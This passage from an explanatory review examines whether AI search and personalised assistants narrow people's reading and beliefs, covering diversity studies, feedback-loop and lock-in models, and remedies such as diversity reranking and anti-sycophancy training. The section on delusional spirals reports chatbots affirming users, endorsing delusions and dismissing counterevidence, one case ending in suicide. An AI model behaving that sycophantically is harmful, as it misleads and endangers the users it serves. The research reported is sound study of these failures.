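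The gain in breadth per reader comes entirely from the answers, since the articles people opened covered no more topics than before. The method may account for part of this gain, because it gives each answer the average topics of the articles it cites, and an answer that cites five articles will often span more topics than any one of them. With a different grouping of the archive into 72 topics, the gain was about 0.3 topics instead of 1. The evidence for a move towards less popular topics is stronger, because the move also appears in the articles people chose to open. The researchers could not trace this move to what people asked or to which articles the tool offered.

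AI answers also changed what people did next. The share of searches that led straight to another search rose from 10 to 22 per cent, while the share that led to an article from the ordinary list fell from 53 to 32 per cent. Some readers opened a cited article instead. Overall, people given AI answers opened slightly more articles than the comparison group because they searched more often.

These answers do not seem to have been personalised. Lee and colleagues describe a tool that works from the question and the archive, with no step that uses the reader's history. infoDOCKET's *Experimental Research Tools* (2024), which reproduces part of the launch announcement, also describes a ranking based on relevance. Chappell's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reports that the newspaper did personalise a later AI product, an audio programme tailored to each listener's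 reading history. The experiment therefore found that AI answers alone did not narrow people's reading, but it could not test what happens when the system also uses the reader's preferences.

The study also could not test a choice between opposed outlets, because every article came from one newspaper. If Ines had searched the archive for seed oils, the method would have recorded the same topic whether the answer cited articles that found harm or articles that found none. Lee and colleagues point out that readers whose topics overlap may not have seen the same facts or viewpoints. The study measured exposure, and the researchers did not ask readers what they believed.

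### Many models, similar claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured the range of claims within each topic. The researchers gave 27 language models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. They used another model to break the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. They applied the same formula as the *Washington Post* study, with *p* as the share of claims in each group. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 web pages that Google returned for each topic's name.

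Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the web pages did. The most varied model, GPT-5, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the pages. The web pages were therefore 18.7 per cent more varied than GPT-5. The university's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026), reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but by the published averages GPT-5 was about 16 per cent less varied.

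Models gave more varied answers when they could consult web pages. On average, the researchers' retrieval system closed about 30 per cent of the gap in variety between a model working from memory and the web pages. It drew short extracts from only the top 20 Google results, so a commercial assistant that runs its own searches might do better or worse. Answers have also become more varied since late 2022 in every model family tested except Qwen. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise and repeat more of their training text.

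A wide range of claims is not always good. The measure does not check whether claims are true, so a model that produced a different false claim each time would score well. Wright and colleagues therefore say that diversity needs to be considered alongside accuracy and relevance.

The comparison also describes what is available to a large population more than what one person sees, since hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on a topic or asks about it in 200 ways. The researchers call their baseline weak because they searched only for the topic's name, and their method probably understates how varied the web pages are. However, the comparison also favours search by including results beyond the first page, which few people look at.

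No users took part, and the models had no information about who was asking. The finding is slight evidence against personal bubbles. If 200 differently worded requests return much the same claims, two people who phrase a request differently will probably read similar things. But these requests were mostly neutral, such as asking for an essay on a topic. The result does not show that models would give the same claims to someone who asked for the dangers of seed oils and someone who asked for their benefits.

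### Fewer links, from different sites

For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues sent 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, in the summer of 2025 and compared the links they got back. They used private browser windows and switched off ChatGPT's memory to keep personalisation low, so this study, too, measures exposure without a personal history.

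The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the traditional engines listed 10.3. Of all the sites that appeared in the study, 37 per cent appeared only in AI search, a quarter only in traditional search and 38 per cent in both. The AI-only share may partly reflect the study's design, because six AI tools have more chances than two traditional engines to find a new site. But individual pairs of engines answering the same query also overlapped by less than 40 per cent on average, so the two kinds of search do draw on noticeably different sources.

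A tool can cite more sites across all its answers while presenting fewer views in each one. Suppose one in five relevant pages disagrees with the usual view on a question, and links are drawn at random. A list of ten links would contain no dissenting page about 11 per cent of the time, and a list of four about 41 per cent of the time. Real links are not drawn at random, and a tool may read pages it does not cite, but a shorter list leaves less room for dissenting pages.

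Products varied widely around these averages. Grok cited no website in 82 per cent of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38 per cent. Among sites rated by a media-rating service, Wikipedia made up 41 per cent of Gemini's citations. The sources of all eight systems, including the traditional engines, leaned somewhat to the left on that service's scale. Because Zhang and colleagues had excluded personal data, this lean came from the systems and the queries rather than from any user's politics.

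### Four kinds of variety

The three studies of AI search can all be right because they count different things.

| Kind of variety | What it counts | What AI search did |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Subjects that readers meet | Widened it within one newspaper (Lee and colleagues) |
| Claim | Distinct statements about one subject | Offered fewer than 40 web pages did (Wright and colleagues) |
| Source | Websites that the system cites | Fewer in each answer, but many that traditional search did not show (Zhang and colleagues) |
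| Viewpoint | Positions on a disputed question | None of the three measured it directly |

A person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. In week three, the answer Ines received cited a newsletter, a podcast and a newspaper, which is good source variety for three links, but two of the three took the same side. If she asked about vaccines, sleep and vitamins, her topic variety would rise, but her evidence on seed oils would be just as lopsided.

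It also matters whose variety a study measures. When everyone reads the same amount, the effective number for a whole group splits into two factors:

variety across the group = variety within a typical person × variety between people

The first factor is the effective number of claims that a typical member sees. The second is 1 if everyone reads the same mix, and for two people it rises to 2 if they read nothing in common. Suppose there are four claims about seed oils, two for the view that they are harmful and two against it, and that Ines and her dietitian friend each give equal attention to every claim they read.

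| What the two of them read | Within a person | Between people | Across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the same two claims | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ines reads the two for harm, her friend the two against | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both read all four | 4 | 1 | 4 |

In the first row everyone gets the same narrow answer, and in the second each woman is in her own bubble. Each sees equally little in both. The last two rows have the same variety across the group, but only in the last does either woman see all of it. A measure of total variety therefore cannot detect a bubble, and a low total, if anything, suggests that people are reading the same things.

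Dividing the *Washington Post* group totals by the averages for individual readers puts the second factor at roughly 9.7 with ordinary search and 8.4 with AI answers, so readers' topics became somewhat more alike even as each reader's range grew. These figures are rough because the published averages leave out people with fewer than two units. They are high mostly because each person read so little, and two people who open a couple of articles each will seldom pick the same subjects.

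If the assistant gave everyone the same incomplete answer, Ines and her friend would read the same thing, and a newspaper or a doctor could correct them both. In a personal bubble, each would get a well-sourced answer that supported her own side, and comparing notes might convince each of them that the other had been misled. They could discover the difference by typing the same question into both accounts. Researchers could do this on a larger scale with the paired windows that Robertson and colleagues used on Google. They would put a disputed question to a person's own assistant and to a blank one, then score which side the cited pages take.

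## What happens over long use and across many users?

The newsletter that Ines clicked on in week one influenced the answer she got in week three, and her clicks on that answer could influence the next one. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2025) describes this as a potentially endless feedback loop, in which people's choices become training data for a model that then shapes their preferences. The loop could narrow what one person reads and, if millions of people share a model, might also narrow what they believe as a group. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, because few researchers have followed real users for long.

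### How a loop narrows one person's sources

Suppose an assistant estimates how likely Ines is to click on a source with the rule

estimate = (clicks + 1) ÷ (times shown + 2)

The assistant gives each source it has never shown Ines a starting estimate of 0.5. At each search, it shows her the source with the highest estimate. She would click on the newsletter 60 per cent of the time and on the heart charity's guidance 80 per cent of the time, but the assistant has no record of either and happens to start with the newsletter.

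| Round | Source shown | Does she click? | Estimate for newsletter | Estimate for charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newsletter | Yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Newsletter | Yes | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Newsletter | No | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Newsletter | Yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Newsletter | No | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The newsletter's estimate is approaching 0.6, which is correct. The charity's estimate cannot change, because the assistant gets data only on what it shows. If ties go to the newsletter, there is a 56 per cent chance from this point that the assistant never shows the charity, although Ines would have clicked on it more often.

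Her tastes stay fixed in this example. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, add the other half of the loop, in which seeing something changes how much a person wants it. In their simplest version, each showing changes her interest in a source by the rule

new interest = (1 + *k*) × old interest + *b*

Zero means indifference and negative numbers mean dislike. At each showing, interest changes by *k* times its current level, plus a fixed amount *b*. With *k* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, an interest of 1 grows to 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, and reaches about 10.8 after 25 showings. With *k* at −0.1, the reader gets bored and the interest fades. In general, interest or dislike grows without limit when *k* is above zero, and interest settles at −*b*/*k* when *k* is between −2 and 0. So whether narrowing continues without limit depends on how the reader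 reacts, and the recommender mainly affects how fast it happens.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a version with random steps. Interest goes to one extreme or the other if the steps have a maximum size and, far enough from the middle, the average step points outwards by at least some fixed amount. A second theorem has very mild conditions but guarantees only that interest will at some time pass any given level. Interest that wandered at random would do that too, so this theorem is weak evidence of a trap.

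They then simulated a user who chose among five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Every recommender that ranked items by her interests or clicks soon showed her mostly the five items that her reactions reinforced most. Random selection also pushed her interests towards extremes, but far more slowly. A small amount of noise in the ranking sped up the narrowing because it helped the recommender find the items she reinforced most, while larger amounts slowed it. If the stock of items is fixed, at least one must keep coming back forever, whereas a steady supply of new items lets a system limit repeats. A news search has new articles every day, but they may come from much the same publishers.

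Nobody has measured *k* for someone who reads about seed oils, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden and hard to measure. Interest also differs from belief, since Ines could read the newsletter every day and slowly lose faith in it. The model therefore describes how the evidence she sees might become one-sided, but not how sure she would be.

Piao, Liu and colleagues looked for similar dynamics in more than 500 million records from a video service and Microsoft News. According to Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, their 2023 model has three states: diverse information, a partial "information cocoon" and a deep one. Showing people more of what they have already seen pushes them towards the deep state, and positive feedback such as clicks amplifies this. Negative feedback and random exploration push the other way.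 Boredom plays a similar role in the equation above, but in this model the user has to tell the system about it.

### Simulated shoppers

Tracking a full loop through many rounds of retraining is difficult with real people. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to compare two types of recommender. A traditional recommender scores the items in a catalogue and picks the highest. A generative one gives each item a short code that runs roughly from general to specific, then writes its next recommendation's code piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence.

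The simulation had about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys, each starting from a real Amazon customer's history. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered each shopper five items, a language model playing the shopper chose one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on everyone's choices. The table shows the overlap between two shoppers' final lists, where 1 means identical lists. It also shows how concentrated the toy recommendations were, from 0 if every toy appeared equally often to almost 1 if a few toys made up all the recommendations.

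| Recommender | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Concentration, toys (first → last cycle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.60 → 0.91 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.57 → 0.76 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.90 → 0.92 |

The variety of categories each shopper saw also fell in nearly every case, though generally more slowly with the generative recommenders. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are less prone to narrowing but not immune to it. The office results fit this conclusion well, but the toy results are more mixed, because OneRec ended with the most overlap and both generative recommenders were more concentrated than the traditional ones throughout.

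Narrowing can also be easy to miss from the outside. TIGER still varied the specific office products it recommended, but it drew them from a shrinking set of broad groups. The share of recommendations with one of the ten most common opening codes, which identify these groups, rose from 27 to 87 per cent.

Yang and colleagues did not check the simulated shoppers against real customers' behaviour, and they ran each setting only once, so the speeds in particular may not carry over. Their shoppers also had to choose one of the five items every time. A real customer can close the page or search for something else, which are the reactions most likely to interrupt a loop. The simulation also covers only exposure, because products such as staplers are not evidence for any belief.

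### A loop that runs through everyone

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when many people share one model. Developers train new versions partly on what users write, and the model repeats those views to users, who may take them for independent confirmation. The researchers use "lock-in" to mean that a population settles on a belief and contrary evidence can no longer easily shift it.

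In the formal model, one AI and a number of users all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each round, everyone takes a new measurement, which is noisy but right on average. The AI combines its own measurements with the users' latest estimates, and each user combines her own measurements with the AI's latest estimate. The AI weights a user's estimate by λ₁ (lambda) times its stated precision, and users weight the AI's estimate by λ₂ times its stated precision. These two values represent trust, and a value of 1 means taking the other's stated precision at face value. Users mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as new information, when it already includes their own earlier estimates.

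A single measurement by one user shows how this goes wrong. It enters the AI's estimate with a weight of λ₁ and comes back to every user with a weight of λ₁ × λ₂. If there are *N* participants including the AI, there are *N* − 1 users, so after one round trip the measurement counts (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ times in total. Each further trip multiplies it by the same amount. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the true value if

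(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and certain to reach it otherwise. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.08, the repeated counts are 0.64, 0.41, 0.26 and so on. They add up to less than two extra measurements, so new evidence eventually wins. With both values at 0.12, the counts are 1.44, 2.07, 2.99 and rising. Old measurements then gain weight faster than new ones arrive, and the group becomes ever surer of an estimate that mostly reflects its first few rounds.

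That estimate counts as false only because it is not exact. In the second example, its typical error is about 4 per cent of the error in a single measurement, because it still averages early measurements from a hundred people. The loop would do more damage if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction and later evidence corrected it, because the later evidence would have little effect on the estimate.

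The condition is also easier to meet for a crowd than for one person. If an assistant adapted only to Ines, *N* would be 2 and λ₁ × λ₂ would have to exceed 1, so at least one of them would have to give the other's estimate more weight than its stated precision warrants. This could happen if the assistant's memory kept her claims and dropped the corrections, as some memory systems did in the tests by Bensal and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows, so a billion users do not automatically meet the condition.

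They say that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data could counteract the loop, but their model leaves both out. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) includes outside correction in a different set of equations. In that model, the system stays stable when people depend on AI moderately and correction continues, but slides into a low-diversity state when dependence passes a critical level and correction is too weak.

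Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred agents, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not stepping down. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model. They believed it was an expert, but it only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On Ginsburg, opinions started split and ended around 0.9. The agents were told to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the topic, so some convergence was to be expected. It is more surprising that they moved to an extreme rather than to the middle.

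### Chat logs before and after new GPT versions

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is the typical size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If that branch is usually a large part of the tree, users are writing about very different things.

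They expected diversity to fall over time, and it did among GPT-4 users, but among GPT-3.5 users the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts rose. They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure it did at all three switches they could test, although some other measures gave a different result for one of them. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after switches, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

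Most other influences change gradually, so it is reasonable to think that a sudden bend on the day of a switch probably comes from the switch, but this doesn't show that the feedback loop was responsible. A new version can differ in what it refuses to discuss, what it does well and whom it attracts to the website. Any of these could narrow what people write about, even if the developer had trained the new version on no user data. Testing the loop would require comparing a version trained on recent users' messages with an otherwise identical one that was not. With only three dates, a coincidence with some other event is also possible. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and write that they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. They point out that AI companies could run randomised experiments on this.

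Diversity of opinion and certainty are separate, so even a proven drop in diversity would not show that people had become more certain. Suppose half of a population is 99.9 per cent sure that seed oils are harmful and the other half is 99.9 per cent sure that they are not. Opinion is then about as diverse as a yes-or-no question allows, yet almost everyone is locked in. If everyone were instead 60 per cent confident of harm, there would be no diversity, but one good study could change all their minds. The formal model predicts that diversity falls and confidence rises together. The chat logs can test only the fall in diversity, and only through the topics people wrote about, which are a limited guide to belief because two people who both mention abortion may hold opposite views on it.

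### Nineteen people who reported harm

Chat logs from people whose beliefs went badly wrong provide more direct evidence about individuals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages supplied by 19 people or their families. Some answered a survey that invited people to share experiences of chatbots causing harm, and others came through journalists or a support group called the Human Line Project. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Where they could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. The harm was severe in some cases, and one participant died by suicide.

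The team read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three preceding messages as context. A code counted as present if its score was above a cut-off. On 560 messages that people also coded, the model matched the majority of human coders 78 per cent of the time. The percentages below are averages across participants.

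| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages |
|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% |
| Gave the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% |
| Claimed that others admire the user | 3.6% |
| Dismissed counterevidence | 2.7% |

In the human check, the majority did not agree with Gemini on three of the 18 messages it marked as affirming, so the true share may be somewhat lower than 65 per cent. The behaviour in the last row is the closest to belief lock-in, but its figure is the least certain because the check confirmed no examples of it. It did happen in at least one case, where a user brought the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted a belief about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence.

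These figures cannot show how common such spirals are, because everyone in the sample was included because of harm. Nobody knows how many other people had similar experiences, or how many had long chats without any trouble. The figures also cannot show that affirmation contributed to the harm. Researchers would need the same count for people who chatted just as much and came to no harm. If GPT-4o also affirmed those people in 65 per cent of its messages, that rate would not help to explain the delusions.

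In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs to study who influenced whom. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will too, and this effect fades over time. The half-life in the table is measured in messages sent by whoever is being influenced.

| Influence | Half-life | Typical increase in the odds, with pushes added up |
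|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 messages | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 messages | 1.5 times |
| User on her own later messages | 2.40 messages | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 messages | 3.0 times |

A model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs significantly worse. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect, which suggests that the chatbot kept delusions going more by repeating itself than by copying the user. If so, an assistant that has once told Ines that seed oils inflame the arteries may keep saying so even if she stops bringing it up.

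Mehta and colleagues point out that one message can predict the next without causing it. When a conversation stays on one subject, both sides will write similar messages even if neither influences the other. The labelling could also have exaggerated the similarity, because the language model that labelled each message also read the three before it and might have labelled a borderline message to match them. An experiment would settle the question, but trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

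Both studies are better evidence about agreement than about retrieval. About half of the logs included talk of the AI being sentient, and about half included scientific theories that the user had supposedly discovered. Search engines have no fair sample of evidence on whether a user has just invented faster-than-light travel, so a retrieval system had little to skew. None of the 28 codes records which sources a chatbot searched or cited. The logs fit the simulated assistant that makes up support better than the one that selects true facts, and the users in them were in a different situation from someone who reads genuine but one-sided studies about cooking oil.

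### Following people for longer

The best evidence on long use would come from randomly assigning people to different assistants and measuring their beliefs repeatedly. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the closest trial to this, with 1,400 American adults. For three weeks, people had four conversations a week with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral assistant, while a control group had none. Each conversation was about a personal problem, and the trial measured outcomes such as whether people preferred advice from AI or from humans. A similar trial on disputed facts looks feasible.

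Studies that track people's factual or political beliefs over months of using a personalised assistant, if any exist, are hard to find. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment that measured how people's beliefs shifted after they read prewritten AI answers, but says it is unclear whether the shifts would last or grow with repeated exposure. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did follow up with people after two months, but each person had had only a single conversation, which argued against their belief.

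Without such a study, results from single conversations cannot be used to predict the effect of many. If each conversation added the four points of certainty that Rathje and colleagues found, and nothing faded, twelve conversations would add 48 points. If half of the accumulated rise faded before each new conversation, the total would level off at about eight points. If nine tenths faded, it would never exceed four and a half. Nobody knows which case is closest, or whether later conversations have the same effect as the first.

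Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* describes the same gap for social media. Researchers have demonstrated each part of the loop between what people engage with, what a system recommends and what people believe, but the effects tend to be small or to depend on context, and the studies measure different things. Connecting the parts would require one study that measures engagement, recommendations and beliefs consistently. For an assistant, that would mean recording users' questions, the sources it cites and users' confidence over several months, with memory switched on for a randomly chosen half of the users.

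## What reduces the risk, and at what cost?

The easiest remedy would be for Ines to search again before making up her mind. Leung and Urminsky tested this and some stronger measures after showing that one-sided search terms shift beliefs. Searching twice did not help, but broader results changed what people believed. Engineers have proposed other remedies that change ranking, memory or the models themselves, but have mostly tested them on software rather than people.

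### Searching again, or more broadly

In the first test, 130 people looked up caffeine's health effects using their own search terms, and the researchers prompted half of them to search a second time. Beliefs before and after searching correlated at 0.58 among people who searched once and 0.73 among those who searched twice. The difference was not statistically significant, but an effective remedy should have lowered the correlation. People apparently did not notice that their first search was one-sided, so they did not use the second to correct for it.

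Thinking about the opposite search worked better. The researchers gave 431 people a one-sided search term, either for caffeine's benefits or for its risks. Before rating their beliefs, half of them considered how those beliefs might differ if they had used the opposite term. The rest considered this only after the rating. The final gap between the benefits and risks groups was 0.87 points on the seven-point scale among those who did the exercise first, and 1.67 among the rest. The exercise takes a moment and roughly halved the gap, but outside an experiment users have to remember to do it.

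In the remaining studies, researchers changed the results participants saw without telling them. Higher ratings mean a more favourable view of caffeine, or of how thinking abilities change with age.

| Topic and tool | People | Ordinary version | Broader version | Average belief, ordinary → broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine, search engine | 193 | Results for the person's own term | Half from "caffeine health risks and benefits" | 4.22 → 4.72 |
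| Ageing, search engine | 770 | Results for the person's own term | A mix of positive and negative results | 3.28 → 3.88 |
| Ageing, chatbot | 793 | The most relevant and accurate answer | A balanced answer of similar length | 3.40 → 3.98 |

In another study of 333 people, beliefs about caffeine also depended on which results the search engine displayed. People did not rate the broader version as significantly less useful or relevant in any of the four studies. In a survey of 101 other people, 84 per cent said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. People who express interest may not use the button, and according to Biz New Orleans, the team still plans to test it in real use.

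These studies measured whether beliefs changed, but not whether they became more accurate. Nobody knows the correct rating for caffeine, so a move from 4.22 to 4.72 could be towards or away from the truth. The averages also don't show whether people who started with opposite views ended up closer together. The best evidence that they do is still the earlier caffeine study, where a broad search term slightly weakened the link between old and new beliefs.

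Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle with a right answer, and people found it more often when they saw random examples. This is the clearest evidence from human participants that fair sampling works as a remedy. But the evidence on seed oils is harder to sample fairly than even numbers are, because nobody has a complete list of it.

### Ranking for variety

A search system can also avoid showing several versions of the same thing. The standard method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), from Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It picks documents one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest

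score = λ × similarity to the query − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest document already chosen

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary ranking by relevance, and λ = 0 ranks by novelty alone. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting at about 0.3 to get an overview of a subject, then moving to about 0.7. The fact-checking system in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) uses λ = 0.75 to choose 10 documents out of 40.

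Suppose a search for Ines finds four pages and the model will read three of them. With λ at 0.7, the newsletter comes first because it is the most relevant.

| Page | Says seed oils are harmful? | Relevance | Similarity to newsletter | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness newsletter | Yes | 0.90 | – | Already chosen | Already chosen |
| Dietitian's point-by-point reply to it | No | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
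| Podcast with a cardiologist | Yes | 0.80 | 0.5 | **0.41** | Already chosen |
| Cook's account of giving up seed oils | Yes | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.40 | **0.37** |

The cook's score falls slightly in the last column because her page has a similarity of 0.4 to the podcast. Ranking by relevance alone would have given the model the newsletter, the reply and the podcast. MMR replaces the reply, the only dissenting page, with the cook's account, so all three pages now say that seed oils are harmful. The new list has more varied wording and adds a topic, what to fry with instead. MMR drops the reply because a rebuttal uses much the same words as the text it rebuts, so it scores as a repeat on a measure of similar wording.

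One solution is to compare conclusions instead of wording. If similarity is 1 when two pages agree and 0 when they don't, the dietitian's reply scores 0.62 and ranks second. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) applies this idea to news by using MMR with a measure of how differently two articles frame an issue.

In tests, MMR usually helps a little. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the known viewpoints on a question fitted into a limited space. Averaged over four sets of questions, MMR covered 92.2 per cent, only slightly more than random selection at 91.4, while ranking by relevance covered 85.7. The paper's own method, which learns from documents already labelled by viewpoint, reached 95.9 per cent, though two of the four sets had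 only six questions each.

Finding every viewpoint on the open web is harder. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected about 3,200 contentious questions. The best retrieval system they tested covered all the listed perspectives for only about 40 per cent of the questions. MMR helped in some settings but not in others.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested whether better selection also changes the answers. For 210 controversial questions, they added true but one-sided documents to the collection until these made up about 19 per cent of the debate documents on each topic. They then scored the answers from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour).

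| What the system did | Score when added documents were in favour | Score when they were against |
|---|---|---|
| Used the five most relevant documents | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Same, with an instruction to avoid bias | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Chose five documents by MMR | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Chose two in favour, two against and one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Same quota, with the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

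The instruction alone did little because it did not add the missing evidence. Without the instruction, the quota was clearly better than MMR only when the added documents took the "against" side. Sorting the documents by stance added about 1.5 per cent to the time needed to write an answer on a graphics processor, or 16 per cent on an ordinary processor. When Yang and colleagues added no one-sided documents, the full method covered more of the arguments and was about as accurate as before. One weakness of the score is that it averages over all the questions, so a system that gave strongly one-sided answers, some for and some against, could also score near zero.

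Whether simple randomness helps is less clear. In Feng, Xu and colleagues' *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), simulated users tried to broaden the films or books a recommender showed them, and mildly random recommendations did not make this easier.

### When should a memory count?

An assistant should follow Ines's decision to give up seed oils when suggesting recipes, but ignore it when telling her about arteries. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of distinction. It paired everyday requests with stored preferences and labelled each pair by whether the model should ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions or let it determine the answer. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help her sleep.

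When the preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 28 per cent, GPT-5 12 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 6 per cent, although the prompt told the models to check whether each memory applied. The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring memories, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. Results from four models, all of which now have successors, are weak evidence of a trend.

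One proposed remedy is to have the model imagine how the user would have worded the request if she had wanted a stored preference to count, and compare that with what she typed. In tests on cases that a commercial assistant had got wrong, this method handled every stored preference correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a model with no special instruction. A plain reminder to check whether memories applied lowered the figure to 13 per cent.

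The benchmark covers everyday preferences, not beliefs about disputed facts. *PairPref* (2026), another benchmark, keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, report that storing memories in files made assistants better at choosing the right preference but also led them to apply preferences where they did not belong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) learns from users' judgements of how an assistant used their memories. Relying on these judgements seems sensible for recipes but could backfire on disputed facts, since people tend not to notice bias in assistants that agree with them.

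Developers could also set fixed limits on what memory may influence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) calls this bounded personalisation. An assistant could freely adapt its tone, length and level of detail. It could adapt on topics that involve people's values only with safeguards, such as being open about what it is doing and letting the user object. Factual accuracy and safety information would be the same for everyone.

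Gârbacea proposes this but does not test it on people. The proposal also may not cover the choice of sources, because an assistant could choose them to suit Ines and still get every fact right. Gârbacea addresses this separately by asking that personalised systems keep showing people diverse viewpoints. A developer who adopted only the accuracy rule would still allow selective evidence.

Users can already turn memory off, but Ines would then lose her tailored recipes, and her wording could still bias the search results. Gârbacea proposes finer controls that would let people inspect, correct and delete whatever a system has inferred, and override particular preferences.

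### Making models harder to sway

The simplest way to reduce sycophancy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic, but *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that this helps moderately and can backfire. The study measured how much a model's agreement shifts when a user's wording leans one way or the other. Telling models to work out what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite nearly eliminated this shift in all six models tested, and the models still responded to real evidence. The instruction resembles the one that removed about half of the effect in Leung and Urminsky's caffeine searchers, but a developer can apply it to every question, so no one has to remember to use it.

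Developers can also change how they train models. Ordinary training gives each answer a single score, which cannot distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that ignores evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) rewarded resistance to pressure and use of evidence separately. This lowered one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points on a standard test and helped in all five models tested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking earlier for problems in the human ratings that developers train with and the criteria that automated judges apply.

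A more direct method is to adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that combining two such adjustments closed 75 per cent of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour on 300 questions.

The main drawback is that a model trained to keep its position may do so when the user is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that remedies should preserve a model's ability to change its mind. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) raises the same concern about internal adjustments, but acknowledges that its test was too small to measure the problem. Bhalla and Gligorić's check for this problem is therefore important.

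Good scores can also reflect an easy test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that leading models hardly ever failed an older set of questions about mirrored opinions and false premises, but still showed sycophancy on personal and moral matters. More importantly for search, these tests assess a model's answers, not its choice of sources, so a model could pass them all and still behave like the factual sycophant in the simulations.

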